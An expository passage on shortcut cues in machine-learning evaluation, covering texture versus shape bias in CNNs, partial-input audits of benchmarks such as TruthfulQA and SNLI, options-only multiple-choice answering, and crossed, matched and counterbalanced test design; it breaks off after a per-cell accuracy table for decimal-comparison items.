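The VQA pairs test whether a model uses the picture, but not which properties of the picture it uses. Researchers long disagreed about which properties matter to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family of image networks that includes ResNet-50. Many believed that CNNs recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Others noticed that CNNs could still classify pictures with scrambled shapes, which suggested that the networks were using texture, such as fur or skin.

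Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first removed the texture from images. CNNs did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they might have failed simply because their training included no images like these.

Geirhos and colleagues kept the images closer to photographs by using style transfer, which combines the content of one picture with the texture of another. They took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all of which the four CNNs in the study classified correctly. They combined these into 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

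The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape share of 95.9%. ResNet-50's was 22.1%, and the other three networks had shares between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet training picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape share to 81%. The network's design was the same, so its preference for texture came largely from the training data. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds of picture and then on ordinary ones alone brought it to 76.7%.

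### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the design of the images and the experiment exaggerated the difference between people and networks. The texture pictures also contained colour and pieces of shape. A "bottle texture", for instance, was a photograph of many bottles side by side. Style transfer spread the texture over the background, so the texture cue covered more of the image than the shape cue. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

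Some control experiments in the 2018 paper bear on these objections. Geirhos and colleagues also made images by filling silhouettes with texture and leaving the background white. People still favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, as you would expect if background texture had contributed to it. In another control, people told to ignore shape and answer by texture still gave many shape answers. This suggests that people have a strong tendency to see shape, but it doesn't rule out an influence from the icons.

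Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured the loss of accuracy. This approach is called *suppression*. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid for global shape and 6 × 6 for local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while preserving edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took part, choosing from category names instead of icons.

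The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

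The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. The same network trained with a modern recipe kept 62% when local shape was disrupted, so this reliance also depends a good deal on training.

The gap between 80% and 28% is hard to interpret without knowing how completely each change removed its cue. Burgert and colleagues checked this by comparing fine detail (for texture) and edges (for shape) before and after each change. By these measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, and the network kept 80% of its accuracy. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left all of the texture and 18% of the shape, and the network kept 28% of its accuracy. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore arise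 because the filter removed only about half of the texture, while shuffling removed most of the shape. They acknowledge that their method reduces cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling can introduce artefacts, such as edges between the pieces.

Comparing people with networks on the same altered photographs avoids this problem. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so the network depended on texture more than people did, as the 2018 paper claimed. It also depended on local shape more than people did. Part of the dispute is over definitions, because the first study counts a picture of many bottles as texture, while under the second study's definitions the same picture contains local shape.

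Burgert and colleagues' results also vary with the kind of image. Reducing texture lowered accuracy much more in networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures than in networks trained on everyday photographs, and removing colour lowered it a lot in most of the medical networks.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) want to keep the aim of the 2018 experiment but rebuild its images and score. They found that many of the original images don't show both cues clearly. When CNNs could choose from the full list of ImageNet classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%. People also often disagreed about what the textures were.

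The shape share is a ratio, so it does not reveal such low figures. A model that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same share as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues therefore report a separate sensitivity for each cue, based on how high the correct class ranks among the model's predictions. Networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately chosen changes to pixels looked strongly shape-biased on the old images, but their sensitivity to shape had not increased on the new ones.

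The standard ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new (0.5 means no preference). The new figure doesn't directly refute the old one, because Kim and colleagues show each cue in a separate image and so measure how well a network can use each cue alone. They also chose ten classes that are easy to recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that are easy to recognise by texture, such as strawberries, which may partly explain the near-even score. Kim and colleagues criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for still relying on ratios.

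### Conflict, suppression and decorrelation

The conflict and suppression results can both be right. Suppose a network uses texture when texture is clear and shape when it isn't. It labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", but it still labels an ordinary cat "cat" when the fur is smoothed away, so suppressing texture doesn't lower its accuracy. Conflict tests show which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, which here is texture. Suppression tests show whether a network needs a cue when the others are intact, and this network doesn't need texture.

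Decorrelation leaves the cue in the images but makes it uninformative. Xiao and colleagues did this with random backgrounds. Above-chance accuracy on such images can't come from the cue alone, so the model can do at least some of the target computation without it. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have it and still follow the misleading cue. Training on decorrelated images, as in the experiment with painting styles, helps to distinguish these cases.

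Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, put these conditions side by side. They took small photographs from ten classes and laid a texture over each one, with one texture assigned to each class. They then fitted probes to predict the object from fixed image representations, most of them from pretrained networks, and varied the probability p that the texture matched the object in the fitting data. For ten classes, the information that the texture carries about the object is

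I = log₂ 10 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/9) bits.

This is zero at p = 0.1, where the texture matches only at the chance rate. It is 0.74 bits at p = 0.5 and 3.32 bits at p = 1, where the texture fully determines the answer.

Park and colleagues tested every probe on four kinds of image: those where the texture matched the object, those where it conflicted with the object, those with the texture removed, and those where the object was blurred and almost entirely covered by texture. The figures are averages over seven representations.

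| p when fitting | Matched: object chosen | Conflict: object chosen | Conflict: texture chosen | Texture removed: object chosen | Object suppressed: texture chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| 0.25 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 66.1% | 23.9% |
| 0.50 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% | 35.8% |
| 0.75 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% |
| 1.00 | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% | 83.7% |

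The first row is the decorrelated condition. The probe recognised the object about 57% of the time whether the texture matched or not, so the representations contain enough information to recognise it without texture. Accuracy was higher with the texture removed, probably because the overlay also hides part of the object.

As p rose from 0.10 to 0.50, accuracy with the texture removed hardly changed, but the probes' answers matched the texture almost four times as often when it conflicted with the object. At p = 1.00, the probe still recognised 35.6% of objects with the texture removed, so it had learned something about them. Accuracy in conflict alone would not have shown this, because it was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

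Degrading the images did not work as a substitute for making the texture uninformative. When Park and colleagues degraded the images used to fit the probes but left the texture perfectly predictive, the probes recognised the object in only 5.6% of conflict images.

Park and colleagues also trained whole networks, starting with decorrelated images (p = 0.10). These networks classified 6.8% of conflict images by texture. After one more pass through training data in which texture was highly predictive, they classified 82.7% by texture, and after 48 passes they classified all of them that way.

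## How can one find out which cues predict the answer?

In most of the picture experiments, the researchers knew which cue to study, and had often added it themselves. Someone who takes over a finished test set doesn't know which cues to look for, and won't find them by checking the items one at a time. The usual remedy is to audit the test set by trying to predict the answers from information that isn't enough to work them out, then measuring how far the accuracy is above chance.

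### The audit as a procedure

1. List candidate cues. Good places to look are the instructions the writers followed, the source of the wrong answers (a different author, a language model, an automatic rule) and any formatting that differs between items.
2. Compute each cue for every item, from text that is too little for the target computation, such as an answer without its question.
3. Fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the cues. It must be unable to perform the target computation, or a good score would have two explanations.
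4. Score the classifier on items left out of the fitting. In five-fold cross-validation, one divides the items into five parts, or folds, fits on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every fold has been the test. The two answers to one question go in the same fold, because they share wording and the label of one gives away the label of the other.
5. Compare the score with chance, preferably by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure many times.
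6. Remove the cues one at a time, then in groups, and see how far the score falls.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a method in which every training and test item is cut down to one chosen part of the input, and a new model is trained from scratch and tested on that part alone. The hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018 were an older version of this method. It needs no list of cues because the model learns them during training, but for the same reason, a high score doesn't identify the cues.

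### Six features of an answer

Namjoo and colleagues took the first route in their audit of TruthfulQA. They computed six numbers from the text of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negation words it contains, the rate of hedging words such as "probably", the word count, the average word length, and the share of its words that are distinct. After putting the features on a common scale, they fitted a logistic regression, which computes

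P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₆x₆))),

where the x's are the six features and the b's are weights chosen to fit the data. Nothing in the formula can represent what an answer is about.

On 790 pairs of answers, with each pair kept within one fold, the classifier labelled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly and had an AUROC of 0.715. Half of the answers are correct, so guessing gives 50%. For a stricter comparison, Namjoo and colleagues reran the audit 10,000 times with the labels randomly swapped within pairs. The AUROC in these runs averaged 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.017, and none reached 0.715.

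They then removed features:

| Features removed | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.689 | 0.715 |
| Number of negations | 0.625 | 0.641 |
| Negation at the start | 0.689 | 0.714 |
| Both negation features | 0.582 | 0.592 |
| Hedging | 0.680 | 0.707 |
| Word count | 0.684 | 0.709 |
| Average word length | 0.688 | 0.690 |
| Share of distinct words | 0.689 | 0.718 |
| Word count, word length and distinct words | 0.685 | 0.674 |

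Negation matters most, and a few words account for most of its effect. "No" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones.

The table also shows why removing cues one at a time isn't enough, since a predictive cue can look useless. Dropping "negation at the start" lowers AUROC by only 0.001, because an opening "no" also adds to the number of negations and that feature makes up for the loss. After the number of negations has been removed, dropping "negation at the start" lowers AUROC by another 0.049.

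### Fourteen benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to thirteen other benchmarks. In each case the classifier had only part of the input, such as the hypothesis, the claim or the answer.

| Benchmark | Task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spotting invented answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spotting invented medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Truth against misconception | 0.715 |
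| MultiNLI | Inference | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Inference | 0.591 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 0.588 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Spotting invented statements | 0.580 |
| FEVER | Fact checking | 0.578 |
| ANLI | Inference | 0.559 |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 0.550 |
| OpenBookQA | Science questions | 0.542 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.509 |
| RTE | Inference | 0.500 |

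Length accounts for almost all of HaluEval's figure but less of MedHallu's, where word count alone gives 0.710 and the six features together give 0.821. A benchmark that reuses another's items can also pick up its cues. The later benchmark HaluBench copied 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval QA, and the six features give 0.971 on those items.

Accuracy is a poor way to compare these sets because it depends on the share of options that are wrong. Three in four OpenBookQA options are wrong, so calling every option wrong scores 75%. The classifier's 75.0% accuracy on OpenBookQA therefore doesn't show that it found predictive cues, even though it is higher than the 68.9% on TruthfulQA. AUROC doesn't reward giving every option the same label.

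The size of a leak is separate from the strength of the evidence for it. PIQA's 0.509 is statistically significant (p = 0.021) but far too small to explain anyone's score. RTE's 0.500 comes from only 277 items, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.435 to 0.571, so RTE could have a leak as large as ANLI's.

The low figures in the table may understate how well surface cues predict the answer. SNLI's figure is only 0.591, but hypothesis-only classifiers do much better on SNLI than one would expect from that figure, partly because many of its cues are particular words, such as "sleeping", which none of the six features captures.

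### Testing every word

A way to catch such words is to treat each one in the dataset as a candidate. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, do this with a standard test for proportions. Suppose a word occurs n times, and a share p of those occurrences are in items with a certain label. If the word carried no information, the share would be about p₀, which is 1/3 for three balanced labels. The test statistic is

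z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

the distance between the two shares measured in standard errors.

For a word with p = 0.40 that occurs 400 times, the standard error is √(0.2222/400) = 0.0236, and z = 0.0667/0.0236 ≈ 2.8. If the word occurs 4,000 times, the standard error falls to 0.00745 and z rises to about 8.9.

A z of 2.8 would be convincing if only one word were tested. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and testing each at the 1% level would flag about 280 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% by 28,000 (the Bonferroni correction), which raises the threshold for z from 2.3 to about 5. The word with 400 occurrences now falls short, but the word with 4,000 still passes easily. For the TruthfulQA counts above, where p₀ is 1/2, the formula gives a z of about 9.3 for "no" and 7.8 for "nothing".

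Earlier studies mostly ranked words by p and excluded rare ones with an arbitrary cut-off. That method finds the extreme cases, such as "nobody" in SNLI's contradictions. The z-test also finds common words that only slightly favor one label. In SNLI, the words most strongly tied to the neutral label are "for" and "to", which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to make a sentence neutral. The word most strongly tied to entailment is "there".

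Models seem to learn these slight correlations too. Gardner and colleagues gave single words, on their own, to an ALBERT model (a relative of BERT) that had been trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect could be different in whole sentences.

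### Why more data doesn't help

Collecting a bigger dataset would not remove a correlation like this. Gardner and colleagues show why with a simple model of a biased data collector.

Suppose that in an unbiased pool of film reviews, half of those containing "amazing" are positive and half negative. The collector draws reviews at random, but throws back a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r. Out of 200 drawn reviews with the word, all 100 positive ones stay, along with 100(1 − r) negative ones. The positive share is then

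100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

The expected share, 1/(2 − r), is 0.5 when r = 0, about 0.67 when r = 0.5, and 1 when r = 1. It doesn't depend on the number of reviews, so collecting more of them the same way brings the measured share closer to 1/(2 − r) rather than to 0.5.

The same bias is easier to detect in a larger dataset. With r = 0.1, the positive share is 0.526 and z is about 0.053√n, which passes 5 only after some 9,000 occurrences of the word, so a bias this mild would go undetected in a small dataset. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer flagged words in a random 24% of SNLI than in the whole. The number of flagged words is therefore a bad way to compare datasets of different sizes, and an unremarkable result on a few hundred items is weak evidence that bias is absent.

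They suggest that the outcome looks as if people discarded sentences this way, not that people literally do so. Under their model, adding annotators, rather than just more data, should help if the annotators have unrelated habits, because their biases then tend to cancel. The biases won't cancel if everyone has the same habit, for example because everyone read the same instructions, as SNLI's workers did.

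### Classifiers that read the options

The cues so far have been simple enough to name. Chandak and colleagues instead trained a language model on the options alone, so it could use any cue that separates right answers from wrong ones. It scored 83% on TruthfulQA, compared with 68.9% for the six-feature classifier. The comparison isn't quite fair, since their model chose between two answers and the classifier judged one answer at a time, but their model probably did find more cues.

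The small model Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when simply prompted with the options, and 41% after training. Even 41% is a lower bound on how well a classifier can tell the options apart, because a better one might score higher.

Some cues are easy to see once one has looked at the item. In a biology question from MMLU-Pro, the right option lists six cell components and is much longer than the rest. In a chemistry question, the right option is "0" and the other nine all end in the unit "J/K", a cue that few people would have thought to list in advance.

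The drawback is that a language model may also use its knowledge of the world. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, studied how models answer without the question. Given only the options, four open models did significantly better than a baseline of always choosing the most common answer letter in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. To check for memorised answers, they replaced all four options with the correct one, so only a model that remembered the letter could succeed. With that prompt and two similar ones, the models did almost no better than the baseline. Accuracy on ARC (school science questions) and MMLU was lower when the models saw the options one at a time than when they saw all four together, so the models were probably comparing options. Sometimes a model could also reconstruct the missing question.

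Newer models do this more often. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. They also read 180 reasoning texts that three other models wrote before answering. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of those where it answered wrongly. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, although these texts passed several consistency checks.

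Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turn this into a rule that an item has a shortcut only if both conditions hold: three strong models, by majority vote, can answer it from the options alone, and the question the models infer doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, options-only accuracy was 83% (coincidentally the same as Chandak and colleagues' figure), but only 6% of items had a shortcut by this rule.

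Six percent is surely too low as a measure of the cues in TruthfulQA. The six-feature classifier uses no knowledge of the world and can't infer the question, yet it still got 68.9%. If a model inferred the question correctly but also detected that one answer is a denial, the rule would count that item as sound. The trained classifier's figure is too high, and the rule's is probably too low. The six-feature classifier gives a smaller figure than the trained one, and its meaning is clear.

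### When a predictive cue is legitimate

Not every predictive feature is a defect. A denial is often the right reply to a myth. For example, "nothing" is a good answer when someone asks what happens if you break a mirror. Namjoo and colleagues concede this, but argue that the answers to a general test of truthfulness shouldn't be so easy to predict from negation.

One way to settle such a case is to check whether the cue still predicts the answer wherever the study's claim should hold. Namjoo and colleagues built 131 new question pairs about myths, in which the true answer is a short, plain assertion and the false one is longer, opens with a negation and contains a hedge. The six-feature classifier, fitted to TruthfulQA, got every pair wrong, as the design intended. On another 131 pairs, with ordinary factual questions and answers written without regard to style, it got 59.5% right. Denial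 is therefore a poor guide to truth outside TruthfulQA, whose writers tended to answer myths by denying them.

Whether that matters depends on what the score is for. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about the word "amazing". It is useful for sorting film reviews because it correlates with praise, but a test of whether a machine understands how people express an opinion has to control for it, because it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They also make the much stronger claim that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious.

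### From a cue in the data to a model that uses it

Models can differ in whether they rely on a cue that an audit has found, even on the same test. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied a benchmark in which a language model reads the log of a failed AI agent and names the step that went wrong. Finding the error should require comparing one step with another. But a classifier fitted on logs from other tasks, which scored each step by its words alone, picked the faulty step in all 311 logs from the agent ALFAgent and in 95.2% of 3,276 logs from a second system. Deleting the phrases that recurred most around errors, such as "repetitive loop", lowered the ALFAgent figure only to 98.4%.

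The ALFAgent logs also contain a cue that requires no reading. Each error comes from an instruction added to the agent's prompt at one step, after which the agent carried on. In 310 of the 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stops at exactly that step.

GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% on these logs, far less than it could have scored by using either cue. To see whether models used the second cue, Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning. This moved the stopping point but not the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. Four small models they had trained on the benchmark's own labels fell by 31 to 99 points, from 99.7–100%. Their original scores would have put them far above GPT-4.1 on the leaderboard.

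The evidence on multiple-choice tests is also fairly reassuring for models that haven't trained on the test. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, assembled 820 commonsense questions to check for reliance on options-only shortcuts, and found no sign of it in 12 language models that also saw the question. In the *BenchMarker* study, removing the items with shortcuts from 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged, but this is weaker evidence because the study's definition of a shortcut is narrow.

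### What a clean audit leaves open

A low score means only that this classifier found little in this part of the input. HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, shows how misleading a low score can be. Other researchers had found that models could often pick the right ending without the context, and released a corrected subset, GoldenSwag, on which prompting with the endings alone worked less well. Chandak and colleagues then trained their classifier on the endings, and it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

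Training a strong classifier doesn't close the gap either, because some cues exist only in combination. Feng and colleagues built an artificial version of SNLI to demonstrate this. They put a code word in each premise (A, C or E) and another in each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the two together determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
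| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine combinations are equally common, a code word alone doesn't predict the label, so neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only classifier can use it, and the word-by-word test gives z = 0 for all six code words. A model that sees both sentences can still learn the table and label every example correctly without any inference.

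Something similar happens in the real SNLI, on a smaller scale. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on the hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so that one word solved about 15% of the items the first classifier had missed. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise word is "camera". A person wouldn't call that a contradiction, but children in SNLI's photo captions tend to smile at cameras, so the word helps predict that label. An auditor could add the last noun to the list of cues and run the audit again, but Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every such combination in advance.

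## How is a set built in which the cues carry no information?

Once an audit has found cues that predict the answer, researchers can remove the relationship by writing new items or deleting existing ones. The true-or-false quiz has 80 aligned items and 20 conflict items, so making length uninformative by deletion means removing 60 aligned items and keeping only 40 of the original 100. Writing 60 more conflict items would give a quiz of 160. For one two-valued cue, deletion leaves a share 2(1 − q) of the items, where q is the share that are aligned, so no items remain when q = 1.

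### Crossing the answer with the cues

The standard plan for new items is a *crossed* design, which psychologists also call factorial. The researcher lists the possible answers and the values of each cue, then writes the same number of items for every combination of answer and cue values, called a *cell*.

Suppose the target computation is finding the larger of two numbers, as in "Which is larger, 9.8 or 9.11?" (The answer is 9.8, because 9.80 is larger than 9.11.) A model could skip the comparison and always choose the number in one position, the one with more characters, or the one with the larger last digit.

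Whole numbers don't allow a full crossing because the numeral with more digits is always larger, which leaves the cell "the answer is the shorter string" empty. Decimals can fill every cell. The table gives one example from each of the eight cells, and each cell contains 50 items, for 400 in all.

| Longer string | Larger last digit | Answer comes first | Answer comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 9.38 or 9.2 | 9.27 or 9.4 |
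| First | Second | 9.81 or 9.4 | 9.11 or 9.8 |
| Second | First | 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.4 or 9.81 |
| Second | Second | 9.4 or 9.27 | 9.2 or 9.38 |

The strings' lengths and last digits determine which row an item is in, but every row has 50 items with the answer first and 50 with the answer second. Any rule based only on length, last digit and position therefore gets 200 of the 400 items right. This includes "choose the longer string", "choose the larger last digit", "always choose the first number" and combinations such as "choose the longer string unless its last digit is smaller".

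Balancing each cue separately is not enough. Suppose we kept only four cells, those of "9.38 or 9.2", "9.11 or 9.8", "9.4 or 9.81" and "9.4 or 9.27". Position, length and last digit would each predict the answer 50% of the time. But a model could get every item right by choosing the first number when the longer number also has the larger last digit, and the second number otherwise. The code words that Feng and colleagues put into SNLI also predicted the label only in combination.

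The easiest way to fill the cells is to generate the items from a template. For example, a template can pair a one-decimal number with a two-decimal number that has the same whole part, where the two numbers end in different non-zero digits. There are 720 such pairs for each whole part. The longer string is the larger number in exactly half of them, so length is already balanced, but the larger number has the larger last digit in 480 of the 720. The last-digit rule would therefore score about 67% on a random draw, so one has to sort the pairs by cell first and then draw equally from each.

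Templates also work for words. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia, a family of open language models, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They built 1,200 prompts like "The author that admires the senators" and 1,200 like "The author that the senators admire", using the same combinations of nouns and verbs in both sets. The largest Pythia model they tested preferred the right form of the next verb in 75% of the first set and 91% of the second. Because the candidate verbs are the same in both sets, the difference can't come from some verbs being easier.

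Each two-valued factor added to a crossed design doubles the number of cells. Ten factors would need 1,024 cells, or 51,200 items at 50 per cell. Researchers therefore cross the few cues they consider most dangerous and control the others with methods that need fewer items.

### Holding a cue constant

If a cell can't exist, the remedy is to hold the cue constant. For whole numbers, that means using only two-digit numbers, so that every item has the same digit count.

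Using only two-digit numbers makes the test narrower. When the tens digits differ, a model can find the larger number by comparing those digits alone. A perfect score on such pairs wouldn't show that the model can correctly compare 99 with 100.

He and colleagues also built number-comparison items, such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", from 1,000 pairs of numbers between 2 and 99. They did not hold digit count constant. In 15% of all possible pairs in that range, one number has one digit and the other has two, so the longer numeral is always greater. If their 1,000 pairs are typical, a model that chose the longer numeral, and guessed when the lengths were equal, would score about 58%. Leaving out the numbers 2 to 9 would remove this small advantage over chance.

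Holding a cue constant can also make a failure harder to interpret. In He and colleagues' simplest grammar set, the model must complete prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are", and the noun nearest the verb is always singular. A model that wrongly agrees with the nearest noun will always answer "is" and score 50%, but so will a model that ignores the nouns and always answers "is". Another of their sets can distinguish these two errors because the nearest noun is sometimes plural.

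### Matching

Researchers can make every item the same length, but they can't make properties such as word frequency identical, so they choose items with similar values across cells.

Psychologists who study reading have long had to match their test items on properties they aren't studying. Someone comparing how quickly people read concrete words ("table") and abstract ones ("justice") needs the two lists to be equally long and equally common, or the result could reflect length or frequency instead. In *Match*, van Casteren and Davis (2007) state that the groups in a factorial experiment, which differ on one or more variables, need matching on every other factor that can affect the outcome. Their program does the matching automatically, and users can weight the properties by importance, according to the MRC CBU Language Wiki's *Match* page. *SOS! An algorithm and software for the stochastic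 optimization of stimuli* describes a program that searches partly at random for the subset of candidates that best meets the experimenter's constraints. According to that paper, most researchers were still selecting items by hand.

Taylor, Beith and Sereno (2020), in *LexOPS*, explain how their program fills a crossed design with matched words. Their example crosses concreteness with how common a word's letter pairs are, which gives four cells. Within a matched set, words must have the same length and similar frequency. The program proceeds as follows:

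1. Choose one cell as the reference. Over the whole run, each cell takes this role about equally often.
2. Draw an unused word at random from the reference cell.
3. In each of the other three cells, find the unused words that have exactly the same length as the reference word and a frequency within the tolerance, and draw one at random.
4. If any cell has no match, discard the draw and try another reference word.
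5. Repeat until there are 50 sets of four words.

The tolerance in this example is 0.2 on the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. A match and its reference word can therefore differ in frequency by a factor of up to 1.6.

A tolerance limits the size of a difference but not its direction, and this matters more for testing models than for testing readers. Suppose the concrete word in every matched set were slightly more common than the abstract one. The difference would probably have little effect on reading times, but a classifier that compared the two frequencies could pick out the concrete word every time. Rotating the reference cell makes such a consistent difference less likely, and auditing the finished set can reveal one.

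Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, showed pictures of written words to image models and fitted probes to predict whether each word was abstract or concrete. Word length correlates with abstractness, and longer words make wider pictures, so they chose 500 words of each kind with identical length distributions. At each length they took the most common words of each kind, which favours familiar words but doesn't make the two groups equally common.

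Karki and colleagues also replaced each word with a blank rectangle of the same width and fitted a probe to the rectangles. They rescaled the scores for words and rectangles so that chance was 0, then subtracted the rectangle score from the word score. They used the rectangles as well when the probe's task was to predict word length, because words can't be matched on length when length is what the probe has to predict.

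He and colleagues matched tokens instead of words. They studied when the part of Pythia that turns internal activations into next-token scores starts to group tokens by meaning, for example by grouping animal names. Because tokens with related meanings may also be similar in length or frequency, they drew random sets of tokens for each of 35 categories, matched to the category on frequency, length and several other properties. They then fitted the same kind of classifier to the real and random sets. In the smallest model they examined closely, all 35 real categories beat at least 95% of their matched random sets by step 1,000 of training.

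Matching did not remove every shortcut. Variants such as "dog" and "Dog" could still end up with one in the fitting data and the other in the test data. When He et al. kept variants together, the median accuracy at the end of training fell from 87.4% to 84.1%, and accuracy on one category fell to chance.

### Counterbalancing and random assignment

Two different words will differ in some way that nobody measured, however carefully they are matched. Counterbalancing avoids this problem by using the same item in every condition. *Tracking novel visual word learning via different methods* compared two ways of teaching 32 very rare French words. The experimenters split the words into two lists matched on letters, syllables and other properties. The match wasn't perfect, and a test for a difference in syllables gave p = 0.096, which is weak evidence of equality with so few words. But half the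 participants learned each word by one method and half by the other, so an unusually easy word would help both methods equally.

For the number items, counterbalancing means asking about each pair in both orders. The 400 items then come from 200 pairs, and anything odd about a pair affects "answer first" and "answer second" equally. He and colleagues counterbalanced their number pairs this way.

Even so, a probe could identify the larger number from Pythia's activations 86% to 89% of the time before the model had any training, when it couldn't have learned to compare numbers. He and colleagues attribute this to the probe learning a value for each number. For example, it could learn from the fitting items that 97 is usually the larger number, then use that when 97 appeared in a test item with a different partner. They conclude that the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model encodes the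 comparison, because the probe was doing the comparison itself. Keeping every test number out of the fitting data should prevent this. The decimal items would need the same precaution, because 9.95 is nearly always the larger number, whatever its position.

Researchers usually randomise features such as names, topics and the exact wording of a question, which have too many possible values to cross and no obvious connection to the answer. Without randomisation, these features can become cues. In one version of a capital-cities test by He and colleagues, each question compared the right capital with the first suitable wrong one from a fixed list. Paris was therefore the wrong option in most items, and a model could have done well by disfavouring it. Another version drew five wrong capitals at random for each of 24 countries. Pythia scored 100% on both versions, so the flaw made no visible difference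 here.

Random assignment balances a feature only on average. The share of items in which a random two-valued feature agrees with the answer has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points with 400 items and 7 points with 50. About one in twenty such features will be more than two standard deviations from an even split. Splitting each cell evenly at random is safer, for example by asking "Which is larger?" in 25 randomly chosen items of a 50-item cell and "Which is greater?" in the other 25.

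### Reading accuracy by cell

A crossed set yields one accuracy per cell, and these are more informative than the overall score. Suppose a model gets the following results on the decimal items:

| The answer is | Example | Answer first | Answer second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, with the larger last digit | 9.38 over 9.2 | 98% | 96% |
| Longer, with the smaller last digit | 9.81 over 9.4 | 94% | 92% |
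| Shorter, with the larger last digit | 9.8 over 9.11 | 62% | 56% |
| Shorter, with the smaller last digit | 9.4 over 9.27 | 50% | 46% |

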